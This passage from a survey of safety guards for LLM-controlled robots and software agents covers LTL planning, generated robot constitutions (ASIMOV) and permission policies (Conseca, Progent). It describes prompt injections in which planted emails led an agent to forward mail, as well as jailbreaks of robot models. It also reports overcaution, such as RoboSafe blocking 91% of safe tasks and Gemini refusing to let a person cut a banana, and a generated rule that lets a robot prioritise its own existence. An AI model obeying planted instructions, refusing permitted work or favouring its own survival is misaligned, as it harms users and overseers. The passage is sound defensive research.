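RoboSafe, another guard in the comparison, uses a language model to generate safety conditions and checks them before every low-level action. It cut the harm rate to 5.75%, the lowest of the six, but blocked 91% of safe instructions, evidently because it wrote many unnecessary constraints. The robot completed only 11.33% of its safe tasks, compared with 64.77% without a guard. AgentSpec matches actions against fixed rules and uses no language model while the robot runs. With AgentSpec, the robot completed 63.76% of its safe tasks, but the rules missed most of the hazards and the harm rate fell only to 35.55%.

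Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) compared RoboGuard with their own system, SafeGate, in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. On a benchmark they wrote, RoboGuard with GPT-4o authorised 39% of unsafe commands and 74.7% of safe ones, while SafeGate authorised no unsafe commands and 92.8% of safe ones. RoboGuard also authorised 28 of 30 hazardous simulated scenarios.

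Twenty of those scenarios involved missing information or a danger that would arise after the robot finished, and RoboGuard authorised all twenty. An instruction to bring "the bottle" to someone breaks no rule, but it may be dangerous if nobody knows what the bottle contains. SafeGate can ask a question, whereas RoboGuard can only accept or replace a plan. The comparison favours SafeGate partly because it tests something RoboGuard wasn't built to do.

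The same experiment also tested GPT-4o on its own, prompted to authorise, reject or query each command. It authorised none of the unsafe commands but only 51.8% of the safe ones, so the result doesn't prove that it recognised every hazard. It does suggest that a model can withhold authorisation from a dangerous command when asked about it directly, yet fail to write a constraint against the same danger when working from a few general rules.

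### Building the plan from the user's own words

RoboGuard's rules come from people other than the user and apply regardless of what the user wants. *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) describes LIMP, a system that instead translates the user's own instruction into an LTL formula and builds a plan to satisfy it.

In one demonstration, the user asks a robot to take a green plush toy to a whiteboard and to watch out for another robot in front of the toy. GPT-4 first writes an ordinary LTL formula, then rewrites it in terms of the robot's skills. With the object descriptions shortened, and "&" for "and", the result is:

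F(near(toy) & F(pick(toy) & F(near(whiteboard) & !near(robot) & F release(toy))))

Each F nested inside another adds a later step, so the robot must reach the toy, pick it up, reach the whiteboard and release the toy, in that order. Vision models find the objects in images the robot has already recorded, and software uses spatial descriptions such as "in front of" to pick out the right ones. LIMP then compiles the formula into an automaton and plans a route through its states. For each leg of the journey, it marks places that would advance the task as goals and places the user wants to avoid as obstacles.

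The formula is weaker than it looks. Under the standard meaning of LTL, !near(robot) applies only at the moment when the robot reaches the whiteboard, so the formula allows it to brush past the other robot on the way. LIMP's planner is stricter because it treats the area around the other robot as an obstacle for that whole leg, but another planner could satisfy the same formula with a riskier route. In his dissertation, Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, gives a pattern that covers the journey as well as the arrival. Applied here, it would be:

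!near(robot) U (near(whiteboard) & !near(robot))

LIMP's advantage was greatest on instructions with several conditions. Quartey and colleagues compared it with two other systems, one in which a language model lists subgoals and one in which it writes a program, on 150 instructions in five real environments. The table shows how often each system produced a plan that met all of the instruction's conditions.

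| Type of instruction | LIMP | Model lists subgoals | Model writes a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, structured phrasing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Complex wording that leaves details implied | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| Complex order of events | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| Complex order and spatial descriptions | 79% | 38% | 38% |

LIMP did less well when an instruction left something unstated, such as when a user mentioned liking fruit and asked for "something I would like". Translating the words into a formula gives the system little chance to work out which fruit to bring.

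LIMP can also turn the automaton back into English so that users who can't read LTL can correct it before the robot moves. The results in the table don't include any such corrections.

Quartey and colleagues describe LIMP's plans as "correct-by-construction" because the planner builds them from the formula and doesn't need to check them afterwards. Quartey explains that such a plan is correct only relative to the formula, the objects the system has matched to the formula's words, and the system's model of what the robot's actions do. Even if all three are right, LIMP has verified only that the plan follows the user's instruction. If a user told the robot to park across a fire exit, LIMP could produce a correct plan to do so. RoboGuard would block that plan if the constraint writer had identified the exit as a hazard.

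The two systems also suit different kinds of formula. LIMP handles instructions that a robot can satisfy in a finite time, such as delivering the toy. No finite run can establish that a robot will never enter a region, because the robot might still enter it later. RoboGuard can check a "never" rule against a finite plan, but it must repeat the check for each new plan.

### Removing syntax errors

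Both systems depend on a model's ability to translate English into logic. Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) found in *NL2TL* that GPT-4 translated only 77.7% of 300 sentences correctly. They counted a translation as correct only if the entire formula was right, since one wrong operator can reverse its meaning.

Chen and colleagues' solution was to train a smaller model, T5, on about 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas. GPT-3 helped draft roughly 15,000 of the pairs, which people then corrected, and the team adapted the rest from earlier datasets about robot navigation and electronic circuits. They replaced specific actions with placeholders, so a sentence became "if prop_1 or prop_2, then prop_3" whether it was about a robot or an office program. They call the resulting formulas "lifted". After some further training on each subject, the model's accuracy was above 95% in all five subjects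 they tested. The placeholders helped the model learn patterns of logic that apply across subjects, but another step still had to connect each placeholder to a real action or object.

Language models are trained on far more Python than LTL, so *LTLCodeGen* (Rabiei, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) asks the model for a short Python program that calls functions such as ltl_and and ltl_eventually. Running the program assembles the formula, and the functions put every operator and bracket in the right place. If the program contains an error, the system sends the error message back to the model for another attempt.

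They tested this on 45 robot tasks in four tiers of difficulty, and none of the formulas had syntax errors. With GPT-4o, the robot completed every task in the first three tiers. The fourth tier consisted of vague requests, such as one from a user with no date on Valentine's Day who wants to watch a romantic comedy. In that tier, 30% of the plans made with GPT-4o didn't match what the user meant, and none of the plans made with the smaller GPT-4o-mini matched.

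The third tier tested the order of events in 15 tasks. When GPT-4o-mini wrote formulas directly, 2 tasks succeeded, 4 failed because the formula had the wrong meaning, and 9 failed because the formula was invalid. When the model wrote Python instead, 4 succeeded and 11 failed because of a wrong meaning. Removing the syntax errors doubled the successes, but it also nearly tripled the number of valid formulas that specified the wrong behavior. These are worse than invalid formulas, which stop the system before the robot moves.

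### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

Small differences in meaning can be hard to notice. Quartey gives the example of F(kitchen & F fridge), a plausible translation of "go to the kitchen, then the fridge". It requires the robot to visit the kitchen and to be at the fridge then or later. But the robot may visit the fridge first, as long as it returns there. The formula would be a poor translation if the user wanted the robot to avoid the fridge until it had been to the kitchen.

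*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) calls valid formulas with the wrong meaning "silent failures". When GPT-4o translated 112 requirements from two aerospace systems without worked examples, only 49 of its formulas had the right meaning. One requirement was that whenever a system was in a valid mode, its output should eventually take one of four values. GPT-4o left out "eventually", so its formula required the output to have one of those values at every moment in that mode. An enforcer using that formula would report a violation whenever the output took time to change.

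Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), current models scored nearly perfectly on most requirements after seeing only a few examples. The remaining errors were mostly in meaning, and several models made the same ones. On one requirement, they often reversed the if-then operator.

For a robot, that mistake could turn a restriction into an order. "Enter ground_2 only if the gate is open" should become G(goto(ground_2) → open(gate)). Reversed, it becomes G(open(gate) → goto(ground_2)), which allows the robot to enter when the gate is closed and requires it to enter whenever the gate is open. The models also had trouble with a requirement that gave different roles different permissions, because their formulas didn't preserve all of the roles. If staff may send a robot into a storeroom but visitors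 may not, a formula that lost the distinction would either let visitors send it there or stop staff from doing so.

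## Generating written rules that a model is told to obey

Some limits, such as being gentle with fragile objects, are hard to express in temporal logic. If the rules are in ordinary English instead, enforcing them requires judging whether an action would break them, so the enforcer is usually another language model.

A list of such rules is called a constitution, after Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. People have to write only a short list of principles. A language model criticises and revises its own answers to fit them, and developers then train the model on the revised answers. In a second stage, a model judges which answers fit the principles better, and its judgments replace ratings that developers would otherwise collect from people.

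*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes ASIMOV, a Google DeepMind project that uses models both to write a constitution of rules for robots and to check instructions against it. The model that checks an instruction receives the whole constitution in its prompt each time, rather than being trained on the rules. Sermanet and colleagues argue that a hand-written list, such as AutoRT's, covers too few of the rare hazards a robot could meet.

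### From a photograph to a rule

Ordinary footage of homes and offices shows few serious hazards, and staging them would put people at risk, so ASIMOV uses models to generate images of them. The process starts with a video frame that a mobile robot, or a person wearing a camera, recorded during everyday tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, suggests a change that would make the scene more dangerous, and Imagen 3, an image model, draws it. From the altered picture, Gemini proposes several roles for the robot. For each role, it writes desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions and, in the same response, rules that would prevent the undesirable ones.

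In one case, Gemini suggested adding a chainsaw to a table that also held a bowl of fruit. It then described the robot as a butler clearing up after a family meal, and as a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure. The butler should put the chainsaw in a drawer and shouldn't swing it around. The construction robot may cut through the table's leg but shouldn't leave the saw running unattended. Gemini wrote four rules for the scene. The most specific was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being", and another called for a clear and organised workspace.

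### Merging the rules

This process produces a very long list of rules, many of them near-duplicates. A program called auto-merge goes through them one at a time. It uses a language model to check each rule for ethical problems and discards any that the model flags. It then uses the model to check whether the rule overlaps with one already in the constitution and, if so, keeps the one the model rates as more important. Finally, it sorts the rules by importance.

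*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) applied auto-merge to about 13,000 rules that Gemini had written from its memory of 824 films, novels and other works about AI and robots. While assembling a constitution of 128 rules, the program rejected 579 candidates for ethical problems and 1,446 for overlap, accepting about 6% of those it considered.

The chainsaw rule would probably pass the ethical check, but it might then come up against a rule such as "I should use tools carefully and responsibly, considering their intended purpose." That rule and a close relative of the workspace rule appear in one of the two merged constitutions that Sermanet and colleagues printed from the photograph project. Neither constitution mentions a chainsaw. The program may never have processed the chainsaw rule, but a list of 32 or 64 rules has little room for rules about single objects anyway.

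Auto-merge also leaves repetition because it compares only two rules at a time. For example, the longer of the two printed constitutions has three rules about seeking clarification.

### Amending a rule by breaking it

In a second program, auto-amend, Gemini invents a situation in which following a rule would lead to a bad result, then rewrites the rule to cover it. The program repeats this until Gemini finds no more such situations or the process reaches a set number of rounds. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of Asimov's First Law, under which a robot may not injure a human being. Read strictly, the law would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amendment requires the robot to minimise harm.

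The chainsaw rule has a similar problem. A tree is a living being, so the rule would stop a gardening robot from pruning one. An amendment might let the robot cut plants when their owner has asked it to and no person or animal is within reach. The next amendment might allow rescues, such as freeing a driver trapped under a fallen branch. These amendments are invented, because the published examples don't extend the chainsaw rule this far. Each exception makes the rule more sensible but also longer, and gives the enforcer more to judge.

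The science-fiction project used a variant in which the model lists a rule's ethical problems directly. One of its rules, which Gemini derived from the play *R.U.R.*, forbade a robot from starting violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense". By its fifth amendment, the rule prohibited self-defence that posed any risk of harm to a human.

Amended rules can also contain loopholes. After two rounds of amendment, one constitution tells the robot to put safety first unless more risk would serve "a greater good for humanity or for my own existence". This exception could let a robot endanger people to save itself, whereas Asimov's laws put the robot's existence last.

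### Scoring 339 constitutions

ASIMOV also includes a benchmark of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. The situations come from the altered photographs, hospital reports of injuries, and ethical dilemmas, some based on science fiction. The validation set has 1,140 human labels. Sermanet and colleagues put 339 constitutions, one at a time, in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, and measured how often it agreed with those labels. They call this rate of agreement "alignment", and random guessing would score about 50%.

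They tested each constitution in two modes. In normal mode, Gemini checked whether the instruction violated the constitution. In "adversary" mode, the prompt also told Gemini that its sense of good and bad was reversed, so it should classify good things as bad and bad things as good, but that it still had to follow its constitution strictly. They reasoned that if the model's own values no longer helped, any remaining accuracy should come from the text of the rules.

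For example, Gemini can apply the rule "Do not exit the fenced area" without knowing what is good, but "Do what is best for humanity" gives it almost no guidance once good and bad are swapped.

The table shows some of the results. The average gives equal weight to the two modes.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
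| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good person" text, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| Nine principles adapted from Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 128 rules from photographs, merged | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| 128 rules from photographs, chosen at random | 11,568 | 86.4% | 69.4% | 77.9% |
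| 128 rules from photographs, merged and amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| 128 rules from science fiction, merged | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% | 81.7% |

The highest average, 84.3%, is far above the 58.6% that Gemini scored without a constitution, but most of that gap comes from adversary mode, where the comparison is unfair. With no constitution to violate, Gemini had to judge whether the instruction was undesirable, and the adversary prompt told it to reverse that same judgment. A model that obeyed the prompt perfectly would turn a normal score of 83.6% into an adversary score of 16.4%, so Gemini's adversary score of 33.6% partly reflects its obedience. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the different question put the base model at a disadvantage.

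In normal mode, the winning constitution beat the base model by only 4.1 percentage points, and the three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, 2.7 points above the base model. Since "Do no harm" contains so little information, much of the improvement probably came from the change of question and from what Gemini had already learned in training.

### Whether generated rules did better

A generated constitution had the highest average across the two modes. The best purely human-written constitution in the main results, a set of nine principles adapted from Anthropic, averaged 78.1%. After Gemini amended those principles ten times, their average rose to 80.9%, and the amended version was only about 8,000 characters long.

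A short text did best in normal mode. Sermanet had written two lines telling the robot to do what a good person would do and to avoid what a good person would not do. After one machine amendment, this text scored 88.8%. (The written discussion credits that score to the original two lines, but in the table of results it belongs to the amended version.)

The effect of amending varied a lot. Five rounds raised a merged constitution of 32 photograph-based rules from 68.7% to 80.6% on average, but Asimov's Three Laws fell from 75.1% to 69.7% after one round and stood at 67.7% after ten. Most of that loss came in adversary mode, probably because "may not injure a human being" is fairly factual, whereas "minimise harm" requires the model to weigh outcomes, which a model with reversed values will do wrongly.

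Merging by itself didn't reliably improve the constitution either. The 128 photograph-based rules that the team chose at random averaged 77.9%, compared with 74.5% for the 128 that auto-merge selected. The team's result comes from only one random selection, and another might have done worse.

It is also unclear how much the photographs contributed. The merged science-fiction rules averaged 81.7%, and 704 rules that Gemini wrote directly, without photographs, averaged 79.6%. Both beat the unamended photograph-based constitutions in the table, but both were also longer, and the science-fiction rules may have had an advantage on the benchmark's science-fiction questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the photographs.

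Small differences between the scores don't mean much, because with 1,140 labels, a score near 85% has a sampling error of roughly two points in either direction. The team also chose the best of 339 constitutions using the same questions that produced its score, which tends to inflate that score.

Short texts showed the same weakness in adversary mode on the companion science-fiction test. The highest score in normal mode was 95.8%, measured on answers about which all the human raters agreed. It came from Asimov's Three Laws after one machine amendment, although the abstract attributes it to generated constitutions. The amendment raised the normal score from 91.0% but cut the adversary score from 70.9% to 45.0%.

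Sermanet and colleagues think that longer constitutions resist the adversary prompt because they are more specific. They might instead resist it because hundreds of thousands of characters about safety dilute a short instruction to reverse good and bad. Testing an equally long but irrelevant text would help separate these explanations. Either way, adversary mode isn't a realistic attack, because a real attacker wouldn't remind the model to obey its constitution.

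The team also tested a more realistic attack, using seven driving examples from RoboPAIR, an earlier study in which researchers jailbroke models that control robots. They assumed that the robot's main model had already produced a dangerous command, then asked a second model to check it. Without a constitution, Gemini caught five of the seven commands. It caught all seven when the team also asked it to list safe and unsafe instructions first and reminded it that the situation was real. It also caught all seven with several of the constitutions, including the one with the exception for the robot's "own existence". But all seven commands were dangerous, so a model that rejected every command would have done just as well.

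### A banana, an egg and 300,000 characters

Sermanet and colleagues also used Gemini as a "Constitution Officer" in live video calls. A person pointed a camera at a table and gave instructions such as using the tool on the left on whatever was on the board. Gemini correctly allowed this when the tool was a knife and the object was a banana, but when the object was a hand, it found a violation of the rule "I should avoid harming living things" and suggested removing the hand.

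At other times, Gemini refused to let the person cut a banana, which it classified as a fragile item, or an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues call the banana refusal a failure of common sense. They don't count the egg refusal as a failure, since people disagree about whether it is wrong to use animals for food.

The rule that protects fragile items is reasonable, and a person reading the list would probably approve it. The mistake came when the enforcing model had to decide what "fragile" covers. In a safety filter for a robot arm, each constraint is attached to a particular object and region, so its scope is fixed before the robot moves. With a written constitution, the model interprets the rule each time it checks an instruction, so it can permit an action one day and forbid it the next under the same rule.

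Other rules were unnecessary from the start, at least in most places. One required the robot to avoid touching door handles "without adult supervision". Sermanet and colleagues note that a healthcare facility might want this rule, and they argue that people should edit each constitution for the place where the robot works. They released the generated constitutions for research only.

The constitution with the highest average is less practical to edit. Auto-amend expanded its 128 rules from about 12,500 characters to almost 300,000, roughly the length of a short novel, which makes it slow to review and slows the model whenever it checks an instruction. A merged and twice-amended set of 32 science-fiction rules averaged 82.3% with about 12,500 characters. The two-point difference is within the likely sampling error, so the shorter constitution would usually be the better choice.

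### Later versions of ASIMOV

Google's later robot work makes more visible use of ASIMOV's questions than of its generated constitutions. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the technical report on Google's first Gemini-based robot models, describes training its reasoning model further on ASIMOV's questions and answers. That model then performed about as well as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash on questions about photographs and injuries. This training stores the lessons in the model's weights, where people can't inspect or edit them as they can a written rule.

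A second version, ASIMOV-2.0, followed later in 2025. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the new version covers rare injuries better and adds generated videos and questions about physical limits. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues used ASIMOV-2.0 to test whether models know, for example, that a box may be too heavy to lift. They also trained models to reason about safety constraints that developers supply in the system instructions. This training is closer to the original idea of a constitution, because the model receives its limits as text.

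Models still had trouble with constraints that depend on the robot's body, and smaller models or those given less time to reason usually did worse. Sermanet and colleagues had suggested that constitutions could help small, fast models that lack safety knowledge. But a small model would still have to read and apply the text, and a very long constitution would reduce its speed, which was the reason for using it.

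The most recent version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests how a robot's reasoning model supervises its actions. It measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The July 2026 announcement describes a reasoning model that can detect people nearby and stop the robot if someone comes too close, but it doesn't mention generated constitutions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* presents semantic safety as one of several layers, alongside physical and operational safeguards, because no single layer will stop every accident.

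### Evolving rules for a group of agents

ASIMOV changes a rule when a model generates a possible problem with it. Another approach is to test rules on agents in a simulation and keep the versions that produce the best results. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, using six agents on a small grid. Two teams of agents gathered materials for separate building projects over 40 turns. The agents could also send messages, attack each other and steal. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminated the agent that had contributed least, so harming a rival could help an agent survive.

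The score for each run was

S = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

with a minimum of zero. Since the simulation always eliminated four of the six agents, survival could not exceed one third and the score could not exceed 0.6.

The language model GPT-OSS-120B controlled the agents and also proposed changes to the rules after seeing the results. The search maintained three populations of constitutions and periodically copied the best from one to another. It introduced a ban on aggression at the fourth iteration. At the 23rd, it added a rule requiring agents to deposit any needed materials immediately, and this rule became the top priority.

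| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be helpful, harmless and honest (written by people) | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Rules written once by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved rules | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The evolved rules more than doubled the score of the human-written ones, but the whole gain came from productivity, since conflict was already at zero under the human-written rules and survival was the same under both. Agents told to be helpful and honest spent 62% of their actions on communication and other social behaviour, compared with 0.9% under the evolved rules. The search had found a better strategy for the game rather than a stronger limit on harm. In one respect the limit was weaker, because the evolved rules allowed aggression in response to an attack, which the human-written rules never did.

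The comparison with Claude also gives an advantage to the evolutionary search, which received every candidate's score. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, but in the prompt they printed, they left out the scoring formula and stated that the game has no explicit winner. Claude wrote rules that permitted attacks and theft when survival required them, which it might not have done if it had known that conflict would lower the score.

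The search was also somewhat unreliable. Three runs with a single population reached best scores of 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, while the two runs with three populations reached 0.530 and 0.577. Kumar and colleagues tested each candidate only twice during the search, but they ran the winning constitution eight more times. It never scored below 0.550, so its advantage in this game is solid. They leave open whether the rules would work in other environments, and a rule about depositing wood would be of little use in most.

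Agents can also write the rules they are operating under. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares evolved constitutions with ones that agents amend through proposals, debate and voting. Letting models write their own constraints could be risky if they share an interest in loosening a limit.

An evolutionary search can also aim at goals other than cooperation. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026), one experiment evolved rules for a group whose only objective was to lower another group's score. With two test runs per candidate, the search did not settle on a stable strategy within 30 generations, and the paper recommends at least five runs for such searches. A simple hand-coded attacker was more effective than the evolved rules. But the evolved rules are in plain language, so people can read them and use them to test whether a cooperative constitution holds up against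 agents that try to exploit it.

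## Writing a permission policy for each task an agent receives

A model has to interpret a written constitution, but ordinary code can check the tool calls through which software agents act. Each call has a name and a list of arguments, such as `send_email` with a sender, a recipient and a subject. Code can compare these with a list of permitted calls, but deciding what belongs on the list is hard.

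On a phone or a server, a developer or administrator decides which files and functions each program may use. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent has no such person, only a user who types a request and may know little about security. Agents therefore often have access to every tool during every task. Security engineers prefer *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its current job requires. If a model writes a new policy for each request, an agent can have least privilege without its user writing any rules.

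### How Conseca writes and enforces a policy

The policy that lets Alice's agent answer urgent work email comes from Conseca, a system that Tsai and Bagdasarian built at Google. When Alice makes a request, Conseca sends it to a language model along with tool documentation, example policies and the trusted context. In the prototype, the trusted context consists of email addresses and categories, file and folder names, Alice's username, and the time and date. The model doesn't see the text of her emails or the contents of her files.

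For each tool, the model writes whether the agent may use it, what patterns the arguments must match, and a reason in English. Here are two of the entries for Alice's request, with the reasons shortened.

| Tool | Allowed? | Conditions | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | Yes | Sender matches `alice`, recipient matches `.*@work\.com`, subject matches `.*urgent.*` | Alice needs to send urgent replies to people on the work email list |
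| `delete_email` | No | None | The task doesn't involve deleting email |

The conditions are regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns, in which `.*` matches any string of characters. The recipient pattern accepts any address at work.com, which is more than the reason beside it justifies.

The agent then starts work. It may read whatever the policy allows, including email from strangers. Before each tool call, a short Python function finds the tool's entry in the policy and tests the arguments against the patterns. If they match, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the function blocks the call and adds the reason to the agent's prompt so the agent can try something else. The agent gives up once its commands have failed ten times.

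The function checks each call separately, so a policy that allows one harmless email to a colleague would also allow a thousand, enough to flood the colleague's inbox. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that future policies could cover sequences of actions, for example by letting the agent reply only to people who asked for a response. They add that such rules are harder to write because the constraint writer would have to think through many possible sequences.

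### The 20-task trial

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested both Conseca and fixed policies on 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files or reporting on low disk space. The agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Policy | Tasks completed | Blocked the planted request? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 | No |
| Loose fixed policy (forbids deletion) | 12.2 of 20 | No |
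| Strict fixed policy (forbids all changes) | 0 of 20 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 | Yes |

Even without a policy, the agent usually failed six of the tasks. Four needed more than the 100 commands the researchers allowed, and two were too complex for it. With Conseca, it failed two more, both of which involved writing notes or summaries of emails to a file. Tsai and Bagdasarian explain that the policies blocked steps the tasks didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and that their basic agent couldn't find another way.

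They give the same explanation for the loose fixed policy, which lost the same two tasks. This is puzzling because creating a file isn't deletion. The agent also usually completed a task that required removing duplicate files, though the loose policy supposedly forbade deletion. The comparison between 12.0 and 12.2 therefore depends on a fixed policy whose exact rules are unclear.

Since the two policies did about equally well on tasks, the case for Conseca rests on a security test that used only one email. The email, apparently from an employee, asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an address at the company. Without a policy, the agent obeyed even when the user had only asked it to sort email into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails, since the user might then have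 wanted the messages forwarded.

One email with one wording can't show how often the policies would stop attacks in general. Many of the tasks were also easy to protect because the agent only had to email its own user, so a policy could block every other recipient. Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary and say a proper evaluation would need data from real agents and their users.

Google now offers Conseca in Gemini CLI, its AI assistant for the command line, as a setting that is off by default. According to the documentation, a language model both generates and enforces the policies, whereas the prototype enforced them with plain code.

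### What the constraint writer can't foresee

Hiding email from the constraint writer protects it from planted instructions, but also prevents it from anticipating actions that depend on an email's contents. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a request to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. The manager might be asking for a meeting, a payment or the removal of a folder, and the constraint writer must set the permissions before anyone has opened the email. If it allows only reading, the agent can't do the work, but if it allows everything a manager might plausibly want, an attacker can request those things by email too.

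Missing information can also make a policy too broad in a less obvious way. In a 2025 talk, Tsai and Bagdasarian showed a policy for forwarding emails about urgent vulnerabilities to the engineer on call. The trusted context listed names and addresses but apparently not who was on call, so the policy let the agent write to anyone at work.com if the subject contained "urgent". It used the same three patterns as the policy for answering urgent email. The planted email from the trial asked for vulnerability reports to go to another work.com address, which this policy would have allowed.

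The request determines how much the constraint writer can decide in advance. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into three groups by what they leave for outside content to determine. The last column below follows from the paper's definitions.

| What the request leaves open | Example | What a policy can specify in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Change my address to the one given here | The exact tool call |
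| Some arguments | Pay the bill in this file | The payment tool, but not the payee or the amount |
| The action itself | Do everything on my online to-do list | Only how to read the list |

Ma and colleagues note that people typically leave something open, because avoiding the details is much of the reason to use an agent.

Developers can reduce the problem by trusting more of the context, but other additions carry the same risk as long email addresses. Conseca's prototype treats file names as trusted, for example, and the sender of an attachment can usually choose its name. Tsai and Bagdasarian also suggest asking the user for missing information, or converting a tool's output into a restricted format before the constraint writer sees it. A restricted format might work well for a bill, where the constraint writer needs only a payee and an amount, but it would work less well for a manager's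 email, which could ask for almost anything.

### Progent's rules

Another option is to let the constraint writer read untrusted text as the work proceeds, but limit the changes it can make on its own. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. The current, revised version of the paper relies on a logic solver to control changes to the policy.

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and gives conditions on its arguments. For example, an invented pair of rules for paying household bills might be:

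allow `send_money` when recipient in ["City Water", "City Power"] and amount ≤ 200

forbid `send_money` when recipient == "City Power" and amount > 150

Conditions can use comparisons, lists, text patterns, and the words "and", "or" and "not". When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code checks the "forbid" rules for that tool before the "allow" rules. It blocks the call if no rule matches. A payment of 180 to City Power would match the first rule here, but the code would block it because of the second rule.

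Each rule also specifies what happens after a blocked call. Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message that explains the problem and reminds the agent of its task. Shi and colleagues use the message by default.

People can add permanent rules, which take priority over the ones the model writes. If an organisation forbids its agents to send files outside the company, no model-written policy can permit it. The model's policy also can't restrict a tool that a person has explicitly allowed.

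### Narrowing and widening

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from alice@gmail.com with the subject "TODOs for the week". A language model writes the first policy from the request and the list of tools. At this point the only clear step is finding the email, so the policy permits only a search for that sender and subject.

The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent now needs more tools. After each tool call, the constraint writer decides, without seeing the result, whether it could matter to the policy. If so, the constraint writer reads the result and proposes a new policy, which the solver compares with the old one.

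Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a *narrowing* if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. Any other change is a *widening*, which Shi and colleagues call an expansion. Progent applies narrowings automatically and holds widenings for approval. One new permission is enough to make a change a widening, even if the new policy removes ten others.

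The policies may allow infinitely many calls, so the solver can't check every call. It searches for a counterexample, a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. After the agent reads the to-do email, the constraint writer proposes adding tools to read recent messages, look up the user's Slack account and post to Slack. The call `read_emails(recent=20)` is one counterexample, so the change widens the policy and needs approval.

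Suppose the approver accepts it. The agent looks up the Slack account and learns that the user's name there is "alice". The constraint writer proposes replacing permission to post to anyone with permission to post only to alice. A counterexample would be a post to alice that the old policy blocked. The old policy allowed posts to everyone, so none exists. The change only narrows the policy, and Progent applies it at once.

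The agent then reads the recent messages, one of which contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. The constraint writer might ignore this instruction. If it instead adds permission to send email, the solver labels the change a widening, and the approver can refuse it. The agent can still post the summary to Slack and finish the job.

### What the narrowing rule guarantees

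Shi and colleagues prove that the set of permitted calls can't grow without approval, a property they call *monotonic confinement*. Even an attacker who completely controls the constraint writer's proposals can't add a permission unless a person or an approval rule accepts it.

The proof covers the size of the set of permitted calls but not whether it contains the right ones. If the account lookup had returned "alicia" by mistake, restricting posts to alicia would also have been a narrowing, so Progent would have applied it automatically. The agent could have sent the summary only to the wrong person. The final policy also places no limit on the text of a Slack message, so a planted instruction could still distort the summary. Shi and colleagues state that Progent doesn't address attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

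The approver also faces the difficulty that Conseca avoids by hiding the email. Both widenings in the example came from text in the inbox, one from a real instruction by Alice and the other from an attack, and the solver gives them the same label. Someone who knows what the user wants has to tell them apart. Progent makes this easier by showing that person only the widenings, although people who receive many such requests may start to approve them without much thought.

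Shi and colleagues argue that Conseca offers no comparable guarantee, because nothing verifies the policies its model generates. But Conseca's prototype writes one policy per task and never changes it, so its permissions can't grow during a task either. It lacks a safe way to add permissions when the agent discovers a legitimate need. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, write that the two systems are hard to compare because they have no shared formal basis. The published results for the two systems don't settle how they compare, since each team used different tasks and attacks.

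### Results on AgentDojo and ASB

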